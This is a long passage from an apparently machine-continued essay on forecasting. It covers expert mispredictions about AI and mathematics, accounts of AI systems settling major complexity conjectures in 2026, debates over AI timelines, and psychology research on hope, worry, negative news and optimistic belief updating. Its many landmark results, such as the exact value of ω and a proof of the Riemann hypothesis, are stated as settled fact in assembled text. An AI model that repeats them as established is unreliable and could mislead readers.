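Other forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That was still false forty years after his deadline. In 1957 Simon and Allen Newell also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, though some mathematicians wouldn't have considered the result important.

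In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. AI programs had become good at finding particular diseases in scans, but they often did worse in hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Reading scans also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

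Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each. Musk had cars to sell, so his dates may be weak evidence of what informed people believed. Google had no cars on the market, but its co-founder Sergey Brin was also too early when he said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. He was right that the technology was feasible, but Google's project, by then called Waymo, did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, about three years after his date, and then only in Phoenix. By 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

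People probably have some tendency to underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it in jobs. A test score measures one ability, while a radiologist or driver has to handle rare cases, and an employer, a regulator and an insurer all have to accept an AI replacement. But Simon and Newell's forecasts about chess and theorems were as narrow and checkable as any benchmark, and they were decades too early. These examples are also famous because they failed, so they can't show how often optimists are wrong. The tournament has less of this problem, since the institute wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers.

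### Conjectures as judgements of impossibility

A forecaster who wants to know how often experts wrongly call things impossible needs a set of such judgements chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hardness conjectures in theoretical computer science come close to such a set. A hardness conjecture is an exact statement that no algorithm can solve a certain problem faster than a given limit. Theorists published these conjectures years before anyone could settle them, and built a large part of their field on them. The mathematician Igor Pak writes in *What if they are all wrong?* (2020) that conjectures inadvertently reveal mathematicians' "experience, intuition and biases", so they are useful evidence about experts as well as about mathematics.

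The best known of the conjectures disproved in 2026 concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions on n on-off switches. Each condition gives a position for three of the switches and is met if at least one of them is in its given position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, a number that doubles with each extra switch. Faster methods existed, but their running time also grew exponentially.

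In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for a puzzle with n switches, where c is some constant above zero. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten switches added.

In late October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, along with a version checked by computer in the proof language Lean. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas the hypothesis requires it to stay above some fixed positive number c. The algorithm also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, on which theorists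 had based many other results. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered.

The factor shrinks so slowly that, leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. An engineer who believed in 2025 that the hardest large 3-SAT puzzles would defeat every computer therefore has no reason yet to think otherwise. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers use now.

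The refutation also does not make other hard problems easier. Fortnow notes that it provides nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many switches that the gain disappears. The results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, but each may still be true for some other reason.

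### A limit that failed by one per cent

Three weeks earlier, two other conjectures had turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent even slightly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

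For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, and the new algorithm's overheads far exceed that saving. So the conjecture was false in the sense theorists cared about, but the result has no practical benefit so far for running 3SUM on a computer. Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, suggests in its post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that theorists could now conjecture a limit of n^1.5 instead, though AI may beat that too.

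People's reasons for believing the conjectures matter more to a forecaster than the size of the improvement. Gasarch's post reproduces a note he had written about two years earlier and never published. Besides his own opinion, the only reason he gave for believing the 3SUM conjecture was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. He found a more persuasive reason to believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. A fast algorithm for SAT, the general form of the switch puzzle, would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in a huge class called NP. He regretted having no similar argument for 3SUM, shortest paths or the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

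Newcomb's evidence about flight was failed attempts. Such failures show that the approaches people tried don't work, and their weight as evidence depends on how many of the possible approaches people tried. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe how one approach remained untried. Theorists had proved that algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths are slow if they may use only certain operations, such as comparing sums of path lengths. Matrix multiplication was a fast technique outside those limits, but it seemed useful only when someone wanted every entry of a large table, and the hard cases needed just a few. The new algorithm uses a matrix multiplication method from 1982 and skips the steps that produce unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other multiplication methods, without success.

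That case fits neither of Clarke's two categories well. The theorists had nearly all the facts, which suggests a failure of nerve, but at least two of them had the right general idea and chose the wrong tools.

### Counting the conjectures

Gasarch scores himself one out of four. He had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths, and the Unique Games Conjecture. The first three were false, and OpenAI proved the fourth in October. Like the others, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that certain problems are hard, in this case even to solve approximately.

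Three failures out of four overstates how unreliable experts are, because only two of the failures were independent. One algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and the shortest-paths conjectures. Theorists had earlier shown how to turn each of these problems into a third one, in order to argue that the third must be hard. Because of those same translations, when the third problem proved easier than expected, so did the other two.

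Settled conjectures are also a biased sample. False conjectures that a problem is hard tend to be settled before true ones, because a single fast algorithm can refute them, while proving a true one means ruling out every possible algorithm, which has usually been far harder. Recently, some true ones have been settled too. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that most theorists had believed.

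AI's successes, like the experts' failures, need to be judged against the total number of cases. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's release of 6 October included solutions to 372 open problems, under 10% of those the company had given its AI. The company must therefore have tried more than 3,700. A prediction that the AI would fail to solve a randomly chosen problem from that set would have had a more than 90% chance of being right.

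Experts were too optimistic about how fast matrices, or tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows like n^ω, where ω was unknown. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" over the decades that ω was exactly 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. Aaronson had been sceptical of his colleagues' confidence because nobody had a strong argument for 2, though he says he had none against it either.

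Forecasts about when a conjecture would be settled fared no better. Gasarch lists his own forecasts for the Unique Games conjecture in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he expected one by 2046. The proof came less than a year after the last forecast, which he counts as literally right but really wrong because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. Fye and colleagues would have scored that forecast as wrong, while Kott and Perconti would have scored it as right.

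Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as Unique Games and the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that nobody was likely to disprove them in the near future. One of the two lasted ten more years and the other turned out to be true. The forecast was good, and more careful than those of theorists who treated the conjectures as settled.

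### What a proved limit rules out

A proved lower bound is much stronger than a conjecture, however widely believed. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, now has such a bound. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that under OpenAI's proof of 24 November, circuits with roughly N√(log N) operations can compute the transform, and no circuit can do it with fewer than a constant times that number.

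The proof applies to linear circuits, in which each step adds two earlier values after multiplying them by any chosen constants. No later discovery, by a person or an AI, can beat the limit within that model, but the theorem doesn't apply outside it. The proof also doesn't account for the time a real chip spends moving data, or for whether the constants are too large to handle accurately. The possible saving is modest. With a million samples, the new method could at best cut the number of steps to between a fifth and a quarter of what the old method needs, before any overheads, and Maier expects scanners and phones to keep using the old method.

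The new circuits don't contradict Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof that the transform needs about N log N operations, because the proof assumes that no constant in the circuit is larger than one. The new circuits must therefore use larger constants. People who remembered the conclusion but forgot the assumption were only guessing that large constants wouldn't help, though their judgement that a faster transform was impossible looked like mathematics. The same applies to the old limits on 3SUM.

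### How people changed their minds

Fortnow had written in 2022 that AI was a long way from his dream of a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and check them. He admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still thinks that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone. Three weeks later, after the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the exact value of ω had come out, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Neither gave a date or a probability, so it will be hard to judge later how wrong either was.

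The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger revision in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). He says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites debates over the preceding three months, progress in fields with checkable answers, and METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic had sped up.

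Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, looked at much the same evidence and kept longer timelines. In a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which Patel summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is consistent with the 20% estimate, because a median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and full automation also requires building robots and getting people to use them.

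Erdil and Patel can disagree without either being careless if they differ on how likely AI was to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026 even with slow progress elsewhere. Suppose two people both start with a 20% estimate that general progress will be fast, and both think AI would have a 60% chance of solving such problems in 2026 if it is. The first person thinks the chance would be 20% if general progress isn't fast, so the results should raise their estimate of fast progress from 20% to 43%. The second thinks mathematics is unusually easy to automate and puts that chance at 50%, so their estimate should rise only to 23%. These numbers are illustrative, and neither Patel nor Erdil has given such figures.

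### Surprise in fields without checkable answers

Mathematics suits AI because a program can check a proof. During training, a developer can reward a model for every correct proof without paying an expert to read it. Checking is just as useful after training. OpenAI's system failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, but this hardly mattered because people could discard the failures. A medical system with the same success rate, giving correct advice to 372 of 3,700 patients, would be worse than useless if there were no quick way to tell which advice was correct.

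AI research is somewhere in between. A researcher can measure whether a change lowers a model's prediction error or speeds up a program, often within hours, which is why Patel thinks the avalanche will reach it next. Other parts are harder to score, such as choosing which expensive experiment to run or noticing that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who objects that AI performs much worse in an ordinary job. He agrees that models learn poorly on the job and that this limits their productivity, and he calls it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and assume it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast for other fields therefore depends on automated researchers fixing this weakness.

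There is still some reason to expect surprises to spread beyond mathematics. The 2022 forecasters underestimated AI on mathematics, reading long passages and exam questions in dozens of subjects, and the same general models improved on all three. The progress in mathematics also involves more than fast searching. Gasarch writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that OpenAI improved a famous result about colouring the plane with an entirely different approach from the one he had assumed, which was to have a computer look for a larger diagram, as people had done before. An ability to find new approaches could well be useful outside mathematics.

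But tests differ from most jobs in that somebody already knows how to mark them. Hinton made his forecast about radiology in the years after AlexNet, following a surprising advance in image recognition, and he generalised from that advance to a job in which recognising images was only one part. That precedent should make a forecaster hesitate to generalise from the Riemann hypothesis to every profession. However, it is a single case, and the systems of 2026 can do far more than the image classifiers of 2016, so it doesn't justify much confidence that the jobs are safe.

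Two of Erdil's forecasts will help to settle the matter fairly soon. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Folding laundry has no built-in score, as games usually do, and it requires a machine to handle cloth. If robots can do it much earlier than Erdil expects, AI will have progressed surprisingly fast at a task very different from mathematics.

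## Experiments on imagining good and bad futures

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions that somebody else had written. Outside tournaments, people can only estimate the chance of events that occur to them. Psychologists have measured which future events people think of. In several countries, people are hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about their country.

### The future fluency task

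Clinical researchers developed the future fluency task in the 1990s to study anxiety and depression. Participants get a short time, often a minute, to list future events they look forward to, and the same time to list events that worry them. The researcher counts the items in each list, so someone with five hopes and three worries has a positive balance of two. The method assumes that people can list more events of the kind they tend to anticipate.

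Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018), in *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, adapted the task to compare people's own futures with their country's in five experiments with 691 participants. Americans listed more hopes than worries for themselves but more worries than hopes for the United States, for both the near and distant future. Canadians did much the same.

In *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*, Peña and Rajaram report a collective negativity bias with an effect size of d = 0.44 for the country's future, meaning that the average gap between worries and hopes was 0.44 standard deviations. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about two people in three would list more worries than hopes for their country.

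Deng, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2022), in *People from the U.S. and China think about their personal and collective future*, gave the task to 40 American and 38 Chinese students in the summer of 2019. Each student listed hopes and worries, for themselves and for their country, over the next week, year and decade, with 60 seconds for each of the twelve prompts. Over the three periods combined, the Americans listed an average of 1.6 more hopes than worries for themselves and 4.5 more worries than hopes for the United States.

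The personal and national prompts weren't quite parallel. Students listed things they were personally excited or worried about, but one national prompt asked what "your country may be worried about". A student could answer that by repeating what commentators say, without sharing the worry. This can't explain the whole result, because Peña and Rajaram asked American students about their own worries for the country and still got more worries than hopes. Deng and colleagues also excluded 23 students who left a prompt blank. Some of them may have been unable to think of a single hope, or a single worry, so the most lopsided answers could be missing.

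Later studies in France, Turkey and Britain also found that people think of more negative than positive events in their country's future. Between 26 March and 8 April 2020, as the first Covid-19 lockdowns began, 912 Americans and Britons listed positive and negative events in their own and their country's past and future. On average, 36% of the events they listed for their country's future were positive, compared with 43% for its past. The effect size for the national future was 0.60.

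The pandemic may also have changed how these people imagined their own lives. Only 48% of the events they listed for their personal futures were positive, whereas people usually list more positive events than negative ones. They mentioned the virus or the pandemic at least 950 times. But nobody had tested the same people before the pandemic, and the usual positive majority didn't return in April 2022, when 101 people, most of them British, did the task after most restrictions had ended. Either the pandemic's effect lasted, or asking for "positive" and "negative" events produces less personal optimism than asking what excites and worries people.

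### Asking without mentioning worries

The original task requires everyone to look for worries, including people who might not have mentioned any. Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025) used a more open question in *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, one that did not mention hope or worry. Between June and September 2022, they gave 862 Americans and 686 Chinese people four minutes to list events they imagined in their country's future. Participants then rated how positive and how negative each event was.

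About half of the Americans' events were positive on balance. The total included neutral events, so fewer than half were negative, and there was no sign of a negativity bias. Yao and colleagues note that Topçu and Hirst also found no bias in an earlier American study that used an open question.

The same person can answer differently under the two methods. An American might name eight worries and five hopes when asked for each in turn, but mention three of each when simply asked about the future. The negative balance is therefore better evidence that Americans can think of many worries about their country than that they expect it to do badly.

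The table compares the main results by country and by question.

| Respondents | Question | Own future | Country's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students, 2019 | Separate lists of hopes and worries | Positive | Negative |
| Chinese students, 2019 | Separate lists of hopes and worries | Balanced | Balanced |
| American and British adults, 2020 | Separate lists of positive and negative events | Roughly balanced | Negative |
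| Chinese students and adults, 2020 | One event for each period, then a rating | Positive | Positive |
| American adults, 2022 | Open list, then ratings | Not asked | Balanced |
| Chinese adults, 2022 | Open list, then ratings | Not asked | Strongly positive |

### Chinese optimism

The Chinese students tested by Deng and colleagues listed on average 0.2 more worries than hopes for themselves and 0.7 more for China. Neither difference was statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a mild negative balance, but large enough to rule out one as large as the Americans'. Deng and colleagues were surprised that the students weren't positive even about their own lives.

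Other studies have found Chinese participants much more optimistic. About 90% of the events that Yao's Chinese participants listed for their country's future were positive. The Americans answered the same open question, so its wording can't explain the difference between the two countries.

Deng and colleagues asked each person about both their own future and their country's, so a Chinese participant who had just described a bright personal future may have felt obliged to describe an equally bright one for China. To avoid this, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, randomly assigned 226 students at Peking University and 220 adults recruited online to imagine either their own future or China's. Each person described one event in the next week, one in the next year and one in 10 to 15 years, and rated each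 from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

The students' average ratings for the three periods ranged from 4.8 to 5.4 for their own future and from 4.8 to 5.7 for China's. The adults' averages ranged from 5.4 to 5.9 for their own future and from 5.2 to 5.8 for China's. All of these averages were above the neutral score of 4, and the ratings for personal and national futures did not differ significantly. Both groups were more positive about the later periods than about the coming week.

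Wang, Mert and colleagues collected these data between the summer and winter of 2020, when China had largely contained Covid-19 and many other countries hadn't. They had already used the ratings of China's future in a 2023 paper, so citing both papers as evidence of Chinese optimism counts the same people twice. But Yao and colleagues also found optimism among Chinese participants in August and September 2022, a few months after the long lockdown of Shanghai.

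Random assignment also can't show whether people wrote what they thought. Someone who avoids criticising China in a survey will probably avoid it even if nobody asks about their own life. Wang, Mert and colleagues acknowledge that self-censorship may have affected the answers.

Turkish participants are negative about their country's future too, so the Chinese optimism, whatever its source, doesn't reflect a simple divide between Western countries and the rest.

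### Control, identity and the state of the country

People may be hopeful about their own lives because they feel in control of them, and gloomy about their country because they don't feel in control of it. Hirst and Topçu, psychologists at the New School for Social Research, discuss this explanation and another based on "scripts", or shared ideas of how a life or a nation's history usually goes. People expect a life to include a graduation, a wedding and children, and a nation's history to include wars.

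Wang, Mert and colleagues tested the explanation that a sense of control makes people hopeful. They asked participants how much each imagined event depended on themselves (or China), on somebody else (or another country) and on circumstances, then subtracted the second and third ratings from the first. If that explanation is right, participants with higher scores should have imagined better events.

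This was true in only one of the four groups, the students who imagined China's future. Their control and positivity scores had a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. In the other three groups the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The students' result is unlikely to be chance, even as the best of four, but it didn't recur among the adults. The students may also have credited China with events they already expected to be good.

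There is some evidence that national identity is a cause, since Chinese participants who identify strongly with their country tend to expect better things for it. In *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, a blog post about the study by Deng and colleagues, one of its authors suggests that people in China feel more connected to a larger group and so see their own future and their country's as linked. This could explain why participants view the two futures similarly, but not why Deng's students were balanced about both while the participants in the 2026 study were positive about both.

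Deng and colleagues suggested instead that Chinese participants are more inclined to "dialectical" thinking (accepting contradictions and expecting things to change). Yao and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire. Chinese participants scored higher than Americans, 3.9 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale, and in the two countries combined, people with higher scores listed more positive events. But within China, higher scorers listed slightly fewer positive future events, and within the United States there was no relationship. The combined result arose because Chinese participants both scored higher and listed more positive events. Dialectical thinking therefore doesn't seem to cause Chinese optimism, and may moderate it.

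People's opinion of how their country is doing now may be a better explanation. Peña and Rajaram cite a French study in which people who thought their government was working badly also imagined a worse national future. Mert and Wang compared American and Chinese participants in a 2025 study, and a summary on the science site JoVE attributes American pessimism to a low opinion of the country's well-being and to negative news. This evidence is also mostly correlational, but if the explanation is right, some of the difference between countries may not be a bias. Chinese incomes had been rising fast for about forty years by 2020, and someone who expected that to continue was extrapolating from a trend.

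### Trying to shift the bias

Peña and Rajaram tried to change the bias by showing people examples. Undergraduates at Stony Brook University in New York spent up to two minutes reading and rating possible future events. The positive examples included a large fall in suicide rates, the negative ones included food shortages, and one of the neutral ones was a new season of the sitcom *That '70s Show*. Some students read that the examples came from fellow students. The students then had five minutes to list worries about the future of the United States and another five to list things that excited them about it.

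The largest of the four experiments had 498 participants, who read examples with no stated source.

| Examples shown first | Average worries listed | Average hopes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Positive | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Negative | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Students who saw positive examples wrote more worries and more hopes than those who saw neutral ones, but the gap between worries and hopes didn't shrink. Its effect size was about 0.3 in all three groups. In the smaller experiments, attributing the examples to fellow students made no clear difference either.

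Peña and Rajaram excluded students who rated the positive examples as neutral or negative. This probably removed some of the gloomiest people from the group that saw positive examples and made that group look more hopeful than it was, but the bias persisted.

One theory of the bias is that bad events come to mind easily because the news is full of them. Peña and Rajaram argue that if so, fresh positive examples should have had some effect, and they think the explanation based on scripts fits the results better. But a couple of minutes with a few examples is very little exposure compared with years of news. The experiments show that the bias is hard to shift quickly, but not whether a longer change in what people read or experience would shift it, or whether older people would respond as the students did.

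### Remembering imagined events

People may also remember good and bad imagined events differently. In *Memory for emotional simulations* (Szpunar, Addis and Schacter, 2012), 48 students each named 110 familiar people, places and objects. A week later, the students saw random combinations of a person, a place and an object, and for each had 12.5 seconds to imagine a plausible event involving all three within the next five years. They imagined 30 positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral events.

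Half of the students took a surprise memory test ten minutes after a set of puzzles began, and the other half took it the next day. In each question they saw two parts of a combination and had to supply the third. The first group got 63% right and remembered positive and negative events equally well. The second group got 32% right and remembered negative events worse than positive ones (d = 0.80) and worse than neutral ones.

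Szpunar and colleagues suggest that emotion helps hold the details of an imagined event together, and that unpleasant feelings fade faster than pleasant ones. They think this could help make the future that people remember imagining rosier than the one they first imagined. This might be one reason people are optimistic about their own lives, but it doesn't explain why the same people are gloomy about their country.

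The result gives forecasters a modest reason to write scenarios down, because someone who imagines a way for a plan to fail may forget the details by the next day. But the students imagined small personal events, not wars or epidemics, and Szpunar and colleagues point out that people tend to remember traumatic experiences well. The test also measured how well the students remembered details, so it doesn't show whether they came to think the bad events were less likely.

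### Hope, fear and climate action

Campaigners disagree about whether a frightening future or an attractive one makes people act. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested both in two experiments with American adults. Some participants imagined a future in which people had dealt with climate change, and others one in which they hadn't. They chose three of ten pictures that matched what they had in mind, such as a thriving or a dying coral reef, and spent at least three minutes describing it. They then rated their hope, their fear and their intention to take actions such as signing petitions, joining protests and using less energy.

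In the first experiment, with 413 people, those who imagined the good future had the highest average intention score, 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who imagined the bad future and 3.6 for those who imagined nothing. In the second, with 440 people, those who imagined the bad future scored highest, at 4.0, compared with 3.6 for the good future and 3.4 for those who imagined nothing. Another group in the second experiment wrote about the present state of the climate and scored 3.9, so thinking about the problem at all may have mattered more than imagining a bad future.

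Daysh and colleagues explain the mixed results in terms of hope and fear. In both experiments, people who felt more hope or more fear had stronger intentions to act, and the relationship was stronger for fear. In the second experiment, imagining a good future raised hope but lowered fear, while imagining a bad one did the reverse, so each exercise strengthened one motive and weakened the other. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on correlations between emotions and intentions, since the researchers didn't control hope and fear separately. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether they did it.

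The results give little support for communicators always dwelling on disaster or always avoiding it. They also are not evidence about which climate future is more likely, since a vivid scenario can motivate people even if it is improbable.

### What comes to mind and what people expect

Listing people's worries doesn't show how likely they think each one is. Someone may write down "war" while thinking there is a 2% chance of it, and leave out "slightly higher wages" despite being nearly sure of them. Counting worries and hopes also doesn't measure their size. A nuclear war and a rise in train fares are one worry each, so a person with six small worries and one enormous hope has a strongly negative balance.

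Among the Americans and Britons surveyed in 2020, those who listed a larger share of positive events for their country's future also tended to say they were more hopeful about it. But bad events can come to mind easily without making people expect to be unhappy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Futures Look Bright* describes five online studies of this by the psychologist Ed O'Brien. People who found it easy to think of bad experiences in their past judged that they had been less happy at the time, but people who found it easy to think of bad events in their future didn't predict that they would be less happy. They seem to have dismissed the events as unlikely to happen to them. O'Brien asked about people's own lives, so people may not dismiss national disasters as readily.

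Psychologists have also rarely asked people to imagine unprecedented events or new technologies, which forecasters find hardest to predict. The climate experiments came closest, but the researchers decided in advance whether people would imagine a good or bad world. In the fluency task, people can give any answer, but they usually have a minute to do so, which favours familiar subjects over ones that take some thought.

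The instructions in the 2026 study ruled out many surprises by requiring each imagined event to last no longer than a day and be plausible given the person's or the country's plans. A participant could have described a wedding, an election or a rocket launch, but not a pandemic or the gradual spread of an invention that nobody had planned.

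## News, belief revision and the case for attending more to bad outcomes

People may think of bad events in their country's future so easily because the news is full of them. Editors may choose bad news because audiences pay more attention to it. Researchers have tested whether audiences do this by measuring how people's bodies react to news clips and which headlines they click.

### Sweat, frowns and clicks

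In a study published in 2019, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir showed television news to 1,156 people in 17 countries. According to *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* (Warren, 2019), each person watched five BBC stories, some good and some bad, plus one good and one bad story from their own country. Sensors recorded their heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Both were higher on average during the bad stories, but many people showed no difference or reacted less as a story became more negative.

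The average effect was small. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, reran the original analysis and found that when a clip became more negative by one standard deviation, skin conductance rose faster by 0.042 standard deviations. Their coefficients imply that the effect weakened as a clip went on and reached zero after about 45 seconds. It was statistically significant in nine of the 17 countries. People in the other eight may still have the bias, because a sample of about 68 participants per country could miss an effect this small. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports the researchers' conclusion that good news has a large audience too, though skin conductance doesn't show which clips people would choose to watch.

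Dubèl and colleagues also repeated the skin conductance test with 97 people in the Netherlands, using four of the original clips. Two were bad news, about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and two were good news, about zoo gorillas going into the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker. The effect was 0.019, less than half the original. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.019 to 0.056, includes both zero and the original figure, so the replication neither confirms nor refutes the original finding. People also frowned more during the bad clips, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the planned analysis. Yet they rated the good clips as more arousing, 6.5 to 4.8 on a nine-point scale.

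Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait, used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

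These are percentages of a small average click rate, 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 views. Other differences between headlines could matter much more. For one story about marijuana, the click rates of four headlines ranged from 0.58% to 0.94%.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing anger, fear or sadness would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. A frightening forecast therefore won't necessarily attract readers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because others can see it. People do share negative articles more, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, which gives journalists a reason to write more of them.

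Even a small preference could fill the news with bad events if editors test every headline and keep the ones that get the most clicks. But the Upworthy experiments compared different wordings of the same story, so they don't show how much readers prefer bad events to good ones. Robertson and colleagues also didn't measure whether readers who clicked came to expect a worse future.

### Good news about one's own risks

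People may react in the opposite way to information about themselves. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for people like them, and in a second session they estimated their own risk again. In the paper's illustration, someone who first says 40% for cancer drops to 31% after learning that the average is 30%. Someone who first says 10% rises only to 14% after seeing the same average.

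The more a person's first estimate differed from the average, the more they tended to revise it. For each extra ten points of difference, people revised by about seven more points after good news and three more after bad news. They remembered the averages equally well in both cases, so forgetting doesn't explain why they revised less after bad news.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this pattern is a statistical artefact. They explained the objection to the blogger Neuroskeptic (2016), in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*. A 15-point fall from 45% to 30% cuts a risk by a third, while a 15-point rise from 15% to 30% doubles it. People who know something about their own risk should therefore revise by different amounts in the two directions, even if they are perfectly rational.

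Suppose a woman believes that her odds of a heart attack are 0.7 times the average because nobody in her family has had one. If she thinks the average risk is 45%, she puts her own at 36%. When she learns that the average is 30%, she should lower her estimate to 23%. If she had thought the average was 15%, she would have started at 11% and should raise her estimate to 23%. But the experiment measures her error as the gap between her first estimate and the 30% average. It therefore records a 13-point revision for a 6-point error after good news, and a 12-point revision for a 19-point error after bad news. She looks strongly optimistic, although she followed Bayes' rule both times. If her odds were above average, the same arithmetic could make her look pessimistic.

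If the arithmetic produces the apparent optimism, people should look pessimistic when they estimate their chances of rare good events. Shah and colleagues found this pattern, and across five experiments they found no evidence of optimistic updating.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that Shah and colleagues had simulated people who mostly thought their own odds were below average, with a mean ratio of 0.70. The mean ratio was 1.12 in their own data and 1.55 in another research group's. At these higher ratios, rational people should look unbiased or even pessimistic. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, calculated how much each of their 27 participants should have revised their estimates under Bayes' rule. Participants should have revised more after bad news, but they actually revised more after good news (d = 0.48).

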